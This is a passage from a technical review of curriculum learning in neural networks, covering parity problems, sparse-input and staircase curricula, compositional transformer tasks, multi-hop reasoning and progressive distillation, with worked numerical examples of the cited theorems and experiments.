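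A network with one hidden layer can solve this with four hidden units if each cloud has a unit that responds to it. Which cloud a unit responds to depends largely on its random starting weights. When two units start moving toward the same cloud and none toward another, further training rarely corrects this. If each unit is equally likely to go to any of the four clouds, four units cover all of them only 9% of the time, ten units 78% and twenty units 99%. The title compares this to a lottery in which a larger network holds more tickets. An overparameterised network has many more units than the task needs.

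The curriculum in this model starts with the clouds up to three times as far from the centre as normal, so that they stand out from the noise. The distance shrinks back to normal over the first tenth of training. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compared this curriculum with training that scattered the same easy examples at random, and with training that had no easy examples. The first comparison isolates the effect of order.

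With four units and moderate noise, the curriculum covered more clouds and reached a lower final loss than either alternative. With heavy noise, no method got far above chance in the time allowed. With very little noise, the curriculum lowered the loss but covered slightly fewer clouds, because the strong early signal fixed each unit on the nearest cloud before random fluctuations could move it. In another test, three of the four units started in the correct positions and the last started at various angles. Easy-first order brought the last unit to the uncovered cloud from a wider range of angles than random order did.

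Order mattered most in long runs. When the 1,000 easy examples made up only a thousandth of the training, scattering them through the run was no better than leaving them out, while putting them first still helped small networks. This is among the clearest effects of order on final performance in the theory. A few spare units helped the curriculum more than they helped the other methods, but with many spare units, all three methods covered every cloud and the curriculum's advantage disappeared.

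They looked for the same pattern in real images. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, they added noise to half of a 10,000-image training set. The curriculum network trained on the clean half and then the noisy half, while another network trained on all the images in random order. The curriculum's lead grew until the layers were about 100 units wide and then shrank. It also shrank as layers were added. On CIFAR-10, they made images harder by surrounding them with a frame cut from another picture, and the lead shrank as the network gained filters. The Fashion-MNIST curriculum ended on noisy images, and the test images were noisy too, so training on noisy images last may account for some of its lead. That doesn't readily explain why the lead shrank in larger networks.

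Weinshall, Cohen and Amir's results with small mammals fit this account, since their curriculum raised the final accuracy of the small network but not the large one. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because developers use curricula successfully in language processing and reinforcement learning, often with very large models. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues suggest that those models may still be small for the difficulty of their tasks, but leave the question open. They also point to proofs that adding units makes the loss of some networks more bowl-shaped. If that holds widely, large networks would gain little from a curriculum for the same reason as Saglietti's one-layer model.

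### What a good curriculum needs

Arora, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *When Does Curriculum Learning Help?*, approach the problem from the other side, with a condition under which a curriculum provably does help. They treat it as a series of tasks, each with its own data. The excess risk ε_t(w) is how much worse the weights w do on task t than the best possible weights. Two neighbouring tasks satisfy their condition if, for any weights w, there are weights w′ within a distance r of w such that

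ε_t(w′) ≤ α · ε_{t−1}(w), with α between 0 and 1

Put simply, if the network does well on one task, there must be a solution close by that does even better on the next. During each task they penalise movement away from the previous weights, just as Saglietti and colleagues did. For tasks with bowl-shaped losses, the expected excess risk then obeys

ε_t ≤ 2rρ/√n + α · ε_{t−1}

where n is the number of examples for the task and ρ is the steepest slope the loss can have. The first term is the cost of the new step, and the second is what remains of earlier mistakes.

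For example, suppose ρ is 1 and the solution lies 10 units from the starting weights. Training directly on the hard task with 100,000 examples gives a bound of 2 × 10/√100,000, or about 0.063. Splitting the same examples evenly among ten tasks, each 1 unit from the last, gives a lower bound if α = 0.5. Each task halves the previous bound and adds 0.02, so the bound settles at about 0.04. Both bounds are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so with plenty of data the difference becomes too small to notice. They also describe the worst case, and real errors may be much lower for both methods.

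The condition concerns how close the solutions of neighbouring tasks are, not how difficult the tasks are. A series that runs from easy to hard can fail it if the easy solution lies far from the hard one. For example, a network that first learns "or" settles far from a solution to exclusive-or. The condition is also hard to use for designing a curriculum, because nobody knows where the solutions are before training. Arora and colleagues list a practical way of checking it as future work.

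Their experiment on handwritten digits used adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images that an attacker has altered to mislead it. The curriculum strengthened the attack in three stages. At the two weaker strengths, it changed accuracy on attacked images by less than a percentage point, from 96.07% to 95.74% in one case and from 92.77% to 93.61% in the other. At the strongest, direct training collapsed to 11.35%, the score a network gets on this test set by always answering "1", while the curriculum reached 95.63%. The gain is very large, but a single collapse may depend on the training settings, as Elman's did. It is also odd that the curriculum did better against the strongest attack than against a weaker one.

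## Are there problems a network cannot learn without easier examples first?

Researchers have proved that some problems take an ordinary network far more training steps without easier examples first, but they have not proved that a network could never learn them. The clearest proofs concern parity, a puzzle in which the network must find which few of many bits determine the answer. A proof can cover every learning rate, which no experiment can do, but these proofs describe simplified training on an unusual problem.

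### The parity problem

Parity asks whether an even or odd number of certain bits are set. Theorists write each bit as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, because parity then becomes multiplication. In a k-parity on d bits, the label y is the product of k of the bits, and the other d − k bits have no effect:

y = ∏ x_i, over the k positions i in a hidden set S

The label is +1 if the positions in S hold an even number of −1s, and −1 otherwise. For example, if the inputs have six bits and S contains positions 1, 3 and 4, the input (+1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1) has the label (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1. The learner sees many inputs with their labels, but not S. A 2-parity, where S has two positions, is the exclusive-or of two bits hidden among irrelevant ones.

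Finding S is easy for a program designed to do it. With 100 bits, five of them relevant, there are about 75 million possible sets. Each labelled example eliminates about half of the wrong ones, so 30 examples usually leave only the right one. The program can avoid checking every set if it has little more than 100 examples. Each example gives an equation in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, and the program can solve these equations by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations. Gradient descent can hardly use the information in the same examples.

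### Why gradient descent gets almost no signal

Suppose each bit is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Early in training, gradient descent changes the weight on a bit mainly according to how that bit correlates with the label. For a relevant bit x_j, the product y · x_j equals the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits, because x_j² = 1. That product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its average is zero. For an irrelevant bit, y · x_j is a product of k + 1 different bits, and its average is also zero. A bit's correlation with the label therefore doesn't show whether the bit is relevant.

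Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a guess at S predicts the labels no better than a coin toss unless it is exactly right, so a learner that has found four of the five relevant bits gets no sign that it is close. In most other tasks, partial knowledge helps. For example, a network that can recognise only a dog's ears will classify dogs better than chance.

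In practice a network gets a weak signal, because its random starting weights combine the bits. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe and colleagues estimate this signal at about d^(−(k−1)/2) for a relevant bit, and d times weaker for an irrelevant one. Detecting a signal of strength s in noise takes roughly 1/s² examples, which suggests about d^(k−1) training steps. With 100 bits, this is roughly 100 steps for a 2-parity and 100 million for a 5-parity, ignoring constant factors.

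Shuffled training can learn a small parity without any easy examples. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities with up to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. For every combination of network, batch size, loss function and type of starting weights, they found a learning rate at which at least a fifth of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. In most of the networks, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. None of a million runs of one set-up succeeded near the start, as some would have if the network had been searching at random. According to their analysis, the weights on the relevant bits had been growing all along, even while the error stayed near chance.

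The computation needed rises steeply with k, however. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) cites a proof that, for gradient descent with limited precision, the number of computations grows like d to a power proportional to k, whatever the network's design or starting weights. If k grows with d, no fixed power of d is enough.

### What changes when most bits are +1

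Now suppose each bit has mean m instead of zero, so that it is +1 with probability (1 + m)/2. The label then has mean m^k. The covariance of a bit with the label, which measures how far the two vary together beyond what their separate averages would produce, is

relevant bit: m^(k−1) − m · m^k = m^(k−1)(1 − m²)

irrelevant bit: m^(k+1) − m · m^k = 0

With m = 0.9 and k = 3, a relevant bit has a covariance of 0.81 × 0.19, or about 0.15, so each relevant bit can be identified individually. With m = 0, the covariance is zero for every bit.

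In this example, when m = 0.9, only one bit in twenty is −1, so most inputs have no −1 among the three relevant bits and their label is +1. When the label is −1, almost always exactly one relevant bit is −1. Each relevant bit is therefore −1 in 33% of the inputs labelled −1, compared with 5% for each irrelevant bit. This difference makes the relevant bits easy to identify from those inputs.

The best value of m depends on k. For a parity of 20 bits, the covariance is about 0.0000014 at m = 0.5 and 0.037 at m = 0.95. Values of m very close to 1 also work poorly, because then nearly every label is +1.

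Theorists call an input sparse if it has few −1s and dense if about half its bits are −1. Sparse inputs are also easier for a person, who could skip every +1 when multiplying the bits by hand. A scoring function that counts −1s therefore requires no teacher network or knowledge of S.

### From sparse inputs to dense ones

Cornacchia and Mossel turned this observation into a two-stage curriculum, with sparse inputs first and then uniformly random ones. The network learns which bits are relevant in the first stage and how to compute the output from them in the second. The second stage is necessary because sparse training data contains practically no inputs with about half −1s. In their experiments, networks trained only on sparse inputs still made many errors on uniform ones.

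They proved that this curriculum learns any k-parity with an even k in a number of operations that grows as a fixed power of d, even when k is large. With one specially chosen loss, it takes about d³k⁸ operations. With the more common hinge loss, it takes about d¹⁹, which is far too many for the guarantee to be practical but still fewer than learning without a curriculum takes once k is large enough.

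Their experiments went better than the d¹⁹ bound suggests. A network with 100 hidden units learned a 20-parity on 100 bits in 16,000 epochs when the first stage used m = 0.95. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at 50% throughout that stage, then fell quickly to zero after the switch. A network trained only on uniform inputs was still at chance after 25,000 epochs, which is unsurprising with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20 bits.

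But the two networks were trained on data from different sources. The curriculum network received sparse inputs that the other almost never received, so the comparison shows the value of sparse inputs, not of their order. Cornacchia and Mossel acknowledge this limitation.

They also constructed functions, called Hamming mixtures, on which such curricula fail. The label is the parity of one set of bits when few bits are +1, and the parity of a different set when many are. A network that starts with inputs containing few +1s learns the first set, which gives it no information about the second. They proved that for any fixed number of stages, there is a Hamming mixture that noisy gradient descent cannot learn in a reasonable number of steps. They conjecture that gradually shifting the mean would solve the problem. Elman's exclusive-or example similarly suggests that easy examples help only if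 they follow the same rule as the hard ones.

### A proof with the same data for both networks

A separation result is a proof that one training method succeeds within a budget on which another must fail. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, gave what they believe is the first one for curriculum learning in which both networks draw on the same data. Their inputs come from the mixture

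D = ρ · D_m + (1 − ρ) · D_0

A small fraction ρ of the inputs is sparse, with mean m for each bit, and the rest are uniform. The curriculum network trains on the sparse inputs alone and then on all the inputs, while the shuffled network trains on all of them from the start. An input is classed as sparse if fewer than (1/2 − m/4) · d of its bits are −1. With d = 100 bits and m = 0.98, the cut-off is 25.5, while sparse inputs contain one −1 on average and uniform inputs contain 50, so the two are almost never confused.

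With the curriculum, a two-layer network with about d weights learns any k-parity in about d steps, as long as k is fixed and ρ is at most about d^(−1/2). Without it, if ρ is below about d^(−4.5), a fully connected network of similar size, even with extra layers, needs at least about d² steps just to get clearly above chance. For 100 bits, this would be 100 steps with the curriculum and at least 10,000 without it, ignoring constants and logarithms.

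The shuffled network fails because each step averages the gradient over a batch, and the rare sparse inputs hardly affect the average. The proof limits its accuracy after T steps to

1/2 + (T · P · A/τ) · √(1/N + c · ρ² · m^(4k) + 1/B)

where P is the number of weights, A the largest gradient the method allows, τ the amount of noise it adds, N the number of possible sets S, c a constant that depends on k, and B the batch size. The 1/N term reflects how little the data say about any one set among so many, the term with ρ² is the help from sparse inputs, and 1/B allows for chance variation in a finite batch. If all three are tiny, the accuracy stays near 1/2 until T is large. The learning rate and the loss function do not appear in the formula at all. Nobody can rescue the shuffled network by tuning them, as Weber and colleagues did for the language model RoBERTa.

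The theorem's assumptions are severe, though. With 100 bits, the fraction of sparse inputs, ρ = d^(−4.5), is one in a billion, and the theorem requires batches of at least 1/ρ², or 10¹⁸ examples. Finding 100 sparse inputs would mean searching about 100 billion. The theorem therefore proves a saving in steps, but not in data. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi state it for parities of six or more bits, but their formula seems to require about nine bits for the full gap between d and d².

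The failure half of the theorem also applies only to noisy gradient descent, which caps each gradient and adds random noise to it. Nobody knows how to prove such a limit for ordinary gradient descent, although it isn't expected to do better on standard networks. The success half trains the first layer alone and then the second, with some of the weights fixed. It uses a covariance loss, which subtracts the average label. Without that subtraction, the irrelevant bits in the example with m = 0.9 and k = 3 would also appear to matter, with an average y · x_j of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the relevant ones.

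The theorem does not isolate the effect of order, because the curriculum also changes how often each kind of example appears. Both networks use the same data, but the curriculum network trains only on sparse inputs in its first stage, so in total it trains on far more of them than the shuffled network does.

### What happened in the experiments

The experiments drop most of these assumptions. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi trained all layers of a network with four hidden layers together, on a 5-parity with 100 bits and m = 0.98. They used a standard squared loss and ordinary batches of 64, and repeated each run ten times.

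When sparse inputs were very rare, the shuffled network needed about a million training examples to get close to perfect accuracy. It needed no more than that when there were no sparse inputs at all, so the rare ones evidently did not help it. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed, most of all when 1% of the inputs were sparse. In that case, the curriculum network could learn parities of five, seven and ten bits from 100,000 examples, only about 1,000 of them sparse. Shuffled training had more trouble as the number of relevant bits rose.

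They also counted training steps, using new examples at every step. The curriculum took the same number of steps however rare the sparse inputs were in the mixture, while shuffled training took more steps the rarer they were. When half the inputs were sparse, the curriculum did worse than shuffling. It also gave no benefit with m = 0.02, where the inputs intended as easy were as dense as the others.

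A very wide two-layer network gave similar results on a 7-parity. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, showed a smaller but still clear gain from the curriculum. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi did not tune their settings extensively, but the pattern generally held across the several batch sizes and learning rates they tried. A 5-parity is too small for the theorem to apply, so the experiments are separate evidence that the effect exists under fairly normal conditions and at sparse fractions far above one in a billion.

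### An order that has nothing to do with difficulty

Order can also help when no input is easier than any other. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) studies inputs that arrive as a random walk, each differing from the one before by at most one bit. If flipping a bit changes the label, that bit is relevant. With 100 bits, five of them relevant, an observer would need about 230 flips on average to identify all five.

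They proved that a two-layer network can extract this information by gradient descent, using a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Their loss compares the change in the label from one input to the next with the change in the network's output. In an experiment with five relevant bits out of 50, a network trained on one example at a time learned the parity from a random walk but made almost no progress with independent inputs. An ordinary squared loss also worked on the random walk, and sometimes did better than their loss.

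The benefit depends on small batches. With large batches and standard losses, the network provably gains little, because averaging over a long stretch of the walk obscures the relation between neighbouring inputs. The walk helps for the same reason as the sparse inputs, by revealing which bits matter, but it isn't a curriculum, because each input on its own is uniformly random.

### Functions that contain their own easy parts

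A staircase function adds shorter products to the long one:

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

A staircase function is a sum of products in which each term multiplies the previous one by one more bit. Networks readily learn such functions from shuffled, uniform inputs. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer network on 30-bit inputs. It learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly, from the shortest term to the longest. With the same settings, it made no progress on the ten-bit product alone, although that product is the last term of the staircase.

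A single hidden unit shows how one term helps with the next. Suppose the unit's output is (1 + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)². Multiplying this out, and remembering that x₁² = x₂² = 1, gives

1 + w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁x₁ + 2w₂x₂ + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂

The x₁ term in the target makes w₁ grow immediately, because the output contains 2w₁x₁. The x₁x₂ term makes w₂ grow at a rate proportional to w₁, so it has little effect at first and a strong one once w₁ has grown. If the target were x₁x₂ alone, neither weight could grow quickly until the other had grown, and both start near zero. The resulting delay is short with two bits but extremely long with ten.

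*SGD learning on neural networks* introduces the leap, the largest number of new bits the network has to find at once when it learns the target's terms in the best possible order. A staircase has a leap of 1 and a lone k-parity a leap of k. Learning takes about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d when the leap is 1. With 100 bits, a six-bit product alone would take about 10¹⁰ steps. Adding the product of its first three bits to the target reduces this to about 10,000, and a full staircase takes about 100. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of this scaling for two-layer networks and certain functions of normally distributed inputs, and conjecture that it holds much more widely. For two-layer networks, *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for learning a function of a few inputs in about d steps.

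A staircase target thus contains the easier steps that a curriculum would otherwise have to supply, and the network learns them in order even though its data are shuffled. A curriculum should therefore help most when the target has no easy parts. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi found some support for this in experiments on sums of two products. Starting with sparse inputs helped the network learn a five-bit product plus a six-bit product containing it. When the two products had no bits in common, it helped the network learn the five-bit one. It hardly helped with a two-bit product plus a six-bit one, where the network could easily learn the two-bit product by itself. They concluded that their curriculum mostly helps with the shortest product in the target.

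### Are parities too artificial to matter?

Most real tasks give some credit for a partly correct answer, so results on parity may not apply much to photographs or text. The best evidence for this objection is in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025), which proves that the difficulty depends on the bits being exactly balanced. Real measurements are almost never balanced that well, and after a small random shift in the inputs' averages, a two-layer network can learn any function of a few bits from about d² examples. For parity, if each bit j has its own mean m_j, the covariance of a relevant bit j with the label is (1 − m_j²) times the product of the other relevant bits' means, which is zero only if one of those means is exactly zero.

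The signal can still be very weak. If every bit has a mean of 0.1, a relevant bit in a 5-parity has a covariance with the label of only about 0.0001, so by the 1/s² rule a learner would need about 100 million examples to detect it. Slight imbalance makes parities with two or three relevant bits easy, but it may not help much with longer ones in practice.

Defenders of parity also cite the fact that every function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, which is where Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues start. For example, the function that gives 1 when two bits are both +1, and 0 otherwise, equals (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4. But containing parities doesn't make a function hard to learn if the shorter ones are there too. This sum includes x₁ and x₂ by themselves, which are easy to learn.

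Some useful tasks do have all-or-nothing answers, such as long calculations, where one wrong step usually spoils the result. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) treats parity as a special case of a wider class of tree-structured reasoning problems, which also includes Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that gets feedback only on its final answer to such a problem is in much the same position as a network learning a parity. Ordinary image classification is very different, since simple pixel statistics already give a network a good start.

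## Must the easy examples come first, or only be present?

In theory, easy examples usually need only be present, as long as they make up enough of the training data for the network to learn from them. When they are very rare, they help only if they come first or are sampled more often. Experiments mostly support this, but in at least one, training on easy examples first worked far better than mixing them with hard ones, and nobody has fully explained why.

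### A task made of repeated steps

The clearest evidence comes from Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. They studied questions that combine information in the prompt with information the network must already have learned. For example, the network is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is asked what day John plays. To answer, it must already know that a quarterback plays football, because the prompt doesn't include that fact.

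In their abstract version, permutations take the place of facts. A permutation rearranges N elements, sending each one to a different place. The network must learn k hidden permutations, π₁ to π_k, which never change. Each example supplies k random permutations, σ₁ to σ_k, and a starting element x. The correct answer is

f(σ, x) = σ_k(π_k( … σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) … ))

This is k-fold composition, and k is the level of difficulty. Here is a case with N = 3 and k = 2:

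| Element | π₁ sends it to (hidden) | σ₁ sends it to (given) | π₂ sends it to (hidden) | σ₂ sends it to (given) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

π₁ turns the starting element x = 1 into 2, σ₁ turns 2 into 3, π₂ leaves 3 unchanged, and σ₂ turns 3 into 2, which is the answer. The network receives the two given columns, the starting element and the answer, but never the hidden columns.

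A level-1 example uses only one hidden permutation and one given one. If we start from 1 and stop after σ₁, the answer is 3. The learner can see that σ₁ sends 2 to 3, so π₁ must have sent 1 to 2. This one example reveals one of only six hidden entries.

The learner can infer much less from the level-2 answer. Since σ₂ sends 3 to 2, π₂ must have sent 1, 3 or 2 to 3, depending on whether π₁ sent the starting element to 1, 2 or 3. The learner therefore learns only a conditional fact, such as "if π₁ sends 1 to 2, then π₂ sends 3 to 3". Each further level adds another unknown and multiplies the number of possibilities by about N.

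### Why the hardest level is not enough

Wang and colleagues turned this difficulty into a proof using statistical queries, a standard model of learning in which the learner never sees individual examples. It can only get the average of a chosen quantity over all the examples, accurate to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent roughly fits this model because each gradient is an average over a batch. An average over n examples is accurate to about 1/√n, so a small tolerance requires many examples.

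A learner trained only on level k provably needs either N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance as small as N^(−Ω(k)), where Ω(k) means at least proportional to k. The computing time or data it needs therefore grows exponentially with k.

With N = 5 and k = 16, fewer than 200 of the examples would contain enough information to identify all the hidden permutations, but a learner might have to search about 2 × 10³³ combinations to find the right one.

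The trouble is that partial knowledge earns almost no credit. Suppose a learner's guess at each hidden permutation is right for F of the N elements. Its answers then beat chance by

(1 − 1/N) · ((F − 1)/(N − 1))^k

With two of five elements right, the advantage is 20 percentage points at level 1 and 5 points at level 2. At level 16 it is about two parts in ten billion, and detecting it would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ examples.

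*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that hardness proofs like this one usually show only that some function in a class is hard to learn, not that a particular function is. The proof also covers only statistical-query methods, so it excludes methods that use individual examples, such as the Gaussian elimination that solves parities quickly.

### Levels in sequence and levels together

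A transformer can compute a k-fold composition with log₂k + 1 layers, because each layer after the first can double the number of steps covered. It does this with attention, which lets one position in the input read information from another. In the small case, the first layer computes where each element goes after one hidden and one given permutation. The first pair sends 1, 2 and 3 to 3, 2 and 1, and the second pair sends them to 1, 3 and 2. The second layer chains these results, so that 1 goes to 3 and then 3 goes to 2. In a longer task, the third layer chains two level-2 results to cover level 4, and so on, so 16 levels need five layers.

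In Wang and colleagues' first positive result, the model trains on levels 1, 2, 4 and so on in order, doubling up to k. In the first stage, the gradient trains the first layer to read the right position, because the given permutations at other steps are unrelated to the answer and average out. Once that layer works, a level-2 problem needs only one more lookup, as level 1 did. Each later stage trains the next layer in the same way. Every stage needs about k⁴N⁶ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is a billion for k = 16 and N = 5, so the guarantee is of little practical use at that size. But doubling k multiplies the requirement by only 16, whereas it would square a requirement of N^k.

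In the second result, the network trains on all these levels at once, with equal weight, and the same number of examples is enough. The layers still learn in order, so the network creates its own curriculum, as it does with staircase functions. Until the first layer has learned something, it spreads its attention evenly over all positions and passes on an average that contains no information about the question. The gradients for the later layers are therefore zero, so the first training step changes only the first layer, the second step trains the second, and so on.

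They ran both procedures on small networks. A five-layer transformer with k = 16 and N = 5 learned the levels in sequence. Its loss on each level fell to zero after the matching stage, and by the end it computed the 16-fold composition perfectly. A four-layer transformer with k = 8 and N = 5, trained on the mixture, learned the 8-fold composition perfectly.

These networks were designed to suit the task, with a depth that matched it and separate output weights for each level, so the levels could not compete for them. Wang and colleagues also fixed the value matrices, the weights that determine what each layer copies, in the form the solution needs. This gives the network no information about the hidden permutations, but it avoids the zero gradient those weights would have if they started at zero. The proofs also assume that k is a power of two.

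A third experiment dropped most of these conveniences. A standard transformer, trained with the Adam optimiser, received 100,000 examples mixed evenly from levels 1, 2 and 4, with the level written at the start of each example. It learned level 4, while a second transformer trained only on level 4 did not. This is good evidence that the easier levels must be present, though the single failed run could also be due to its settings. The experiment did not compare the mixture with a staged order.

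### How rare can the easy examples be?

In these mixtures, the easiest level had as much weight as any other. In the parity theorem of Abbe and colleagues, by contrast, fewer than one in a hundred million 100-bit inputs is easy, and the easy ones help only if the network trains on them first.

The difference comes down to how much of the gradient the easy examples supply. Suppose they carry a signal of strength c and make up a share ρ of the data. The average over a mixed batch contains a signal of only ρc, and detecting it takes roughly 1/(ρc)² examples. Training on the easy examples alone takes about 1/c². For a 5-parity whose sparse bits have a mean of 0.98, c is about 0.037, which gives these rough figures:

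| Share of easy inputs | Signal in a mixed batch | Examples needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (easy stage of a curriculum) | 0.037 | 750 |
| 50% | 0.018 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 75,000 |
| 1% | 0.00037 | 7.5 million |

Abbe and colleagues' shuffled network could learn this parity from about a million hard examples alone. If easy examples made up 1% of the data, the network would learn from the hard ones before the easy ones could help, whereas at 10% the easy ones would help it directly. These estimates ignore constant factors, but they fit the experiments fairly well, since the curriculum saved the most data at 1%.

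Anyone who can identify scarce easy examples to put them first can also make up for the scarcity by repeating them more often in a shuffled mixture. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) argues that the essential factor is the overall mix of training data, not its order.

They proved it for parities with some wrong labels. Gaussian elimination fails on these, and theorists believe no efficient program can learn them from uniform inputs. Their training data are half uniform and half sparse. With 100 bits, each bit in the sparse half is +1 99% of the time. A purpose-built algorithm can learn any parity on d bits from about d² of these examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the result holds whatever inputs the learner later receives. They proved a similar result for a simplified form of gradient descent.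 In experiments, ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer network learned parities from this kind of data, even those with many relevant bits.

But choosing the training data can amount to giving away the answer. Medvedev and colleagues also proved that any function a reasonably small circuit can compute is learnable if the choice of inputs may depend on the function. Their proof uses a specially built network that ignores the labels and decodes a description of the function from the inputs, which they call a form of cheating. It is still unknown whether a standard network could learn every such function from some well-chosen mixture, so the claim that a mixture can always replace a curriculum remains a conjecture.

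The training mix also doesn't have to match the test mix, and a different one can improve performance. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Shift is Good* when they calculated the best training proportions for a variety of settings, including one that combines several skills.

### A case where mixing was not enough

The strongest evidence that order matters comes from Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that chain the facts together, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". The models had to answer without writing out the people in between. A question that chains k facts is called a k-hop question.

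The larger dataset had 500 people and 20 relations. The model needed 20,000 training questions to learn two-hop questions, 200,000 for three-hop questions and two million for four-hop questions. The cause was the number of possible combinations of relations, which grows from 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 training questions.

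They then added the same easier questions in two ways, with the same number of training steps in each. Mixing them in gave modest gains, and the model still needed two million four-hop questions. Training on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones, cut that number to 100,000.

Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests that the mixture should also work. It may have failed because too few of its examples were easy. Yao and colleagues kept the number of easier questions fixed as they added four-hop ones, so the easier questions' share shrank as the budget grew. But the mixture also failed at the smaller budgets, where that share was larger. The staged model also practised the easier questions more, because it trained on nothing else in its early stages.

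Yao and colleagues favour another explanation. They found that their models look up the people in a chain one after another, layer by layer. According to them, the staged model learns the lookup for the first link early and adds the later links to it, while a model without stages has to learn the whole chain at once. Reshuffling the questions the staged model saw, as with the ten sums, would test this directly.

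### Intermediate steps in place of easier problems

Training data can also break up a hard problem by including the intermediate steps. Take a 3-parity whose relevant bits are 1, 3 and 4, and the input (+1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1). The running products of the relevant bits are +1, −1 and +1. The first product is the first relevant bit, and dividing each later product by the one before it gives the other two, −1 and −1. Over a handful of examples, a learner can match each of these three values to a position in the input. This splits the hard problem into three easy ones, all of which are present in every example.

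Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied whether a network can learn this way and then do without the steps. In one task, transformers had to sum as many as 25 numbers modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. Transformers trained only on the final total never learned the task, while those trained to write out every running total learned it easily. The researchers then removed the written totals one at a time during training, and the network often ended up giving the correct answer directly. They also proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parities in this way.

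Removing the steps gradually is itself a curriculum, so they also tried a mixture. A network with one hidden layer had to learn a parity of 12 bits out of 25, with 10% of the labels wrong. The training inputs included the running parities as hints, but the test inputs did not. Training without hints failed. Removing the hints in stages worked, and so did training on the data from all the stages shuffled together.

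A transformer could also learn the clock-face task from examples with different amounts of working, provided each example indicated how long its answer would be. When allowed to write out all its steps, this network did better than the staged one on numbers sampled differently from those in training. The staged network had lost much of that ability as training removed its steps.

Written steps remove the need for an order, but somebody has to know them. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that makes its own easier problems instead. The task is to find the final state of a process after T steps, where each state depends only on the previous state and the current input, so any stretch of a long problem is a shorter problem of the same kind. The learner asks for the correct state at points it chooses, trains on short stretches, and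 chains what it has learned.

Labelling every step of a T-step problem would take T labels. The total number of labels the learner needs grows like 2 to a power of roughly √(log T), slower than any fixed power of T. In a second version, the learner starts with a weak model and finds out only whether its final answers are right. The model then needs a reasonable success rate only on short stretches. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish 100 steps correctly in 37% of attempts, but 10,000 steps in practically none. The analysis assumes no randomness and no memory beyond the current state, and Rajaraman and colleagues describe both assumptions as strong simplifications.

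### Learning from a half-trained teacher

A curriculum can also come from the labels while the inputs stay the same. In distillation, a small student network learns to match the outputs of a larger teacher. In progressive distillation, the student learns from copies of the teacher saved at successive points in its training. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed why this can work better than learning from the finished teacher.

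Panigrahi and colleagues used a parity of six relevant bits out of 100. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units and each student had 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed near chance for about ten million steps and then rose sharply. Each student trained for a million steps on one saved copy of the teacher, and then on the finished teacher. A copy from the middle of the rise, at 10.2 million steps, brought the student to 100% accuracy. Copies from the beginning and end of the rise, at 9.7 and 10.8 million steps, did not.

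The half-trained teacher helps because of its mistakes. Its answers are correlated with each of the six relevant bits, so the student can find those bits one by one. The correct labels have no correlation with any single bit, and neither do the answers of a finished teacher, which are almost always correct. In the theoretical analysis, finding the bits takes a number of examples that grows roughly as k², compared with d^(k−1) from the labels alone, which is about ten billion for this parity. The student then needs many more examples to learn how to combine the bits. Panigrahi and colleagues had converted the teacher's outputs to nearly all-or-nothing answers, which rules out the usual explanation that a teacher helps by showing how confident it is.

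They found a similar pattern in language. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the most useful saved copy of the teacher was the one that relied most on neighbouring words, made before the teacher had learned to use longer contexts. Students trained on a series of copies also filled in missing words more accurately, both on the artificial grammar and on text from Wikipedia and books.

In this method, the teacher learns without a curriculum so that the student doesn't have to. The large teacher found the six bits from shuffled data by having many more units searching at once, and it took ten million steps. A small network may need an order that a larger one doesn't, but here that order exists only because the larger network had already solved the problem.

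## Does the order of learning shape how a network organises what it knows?

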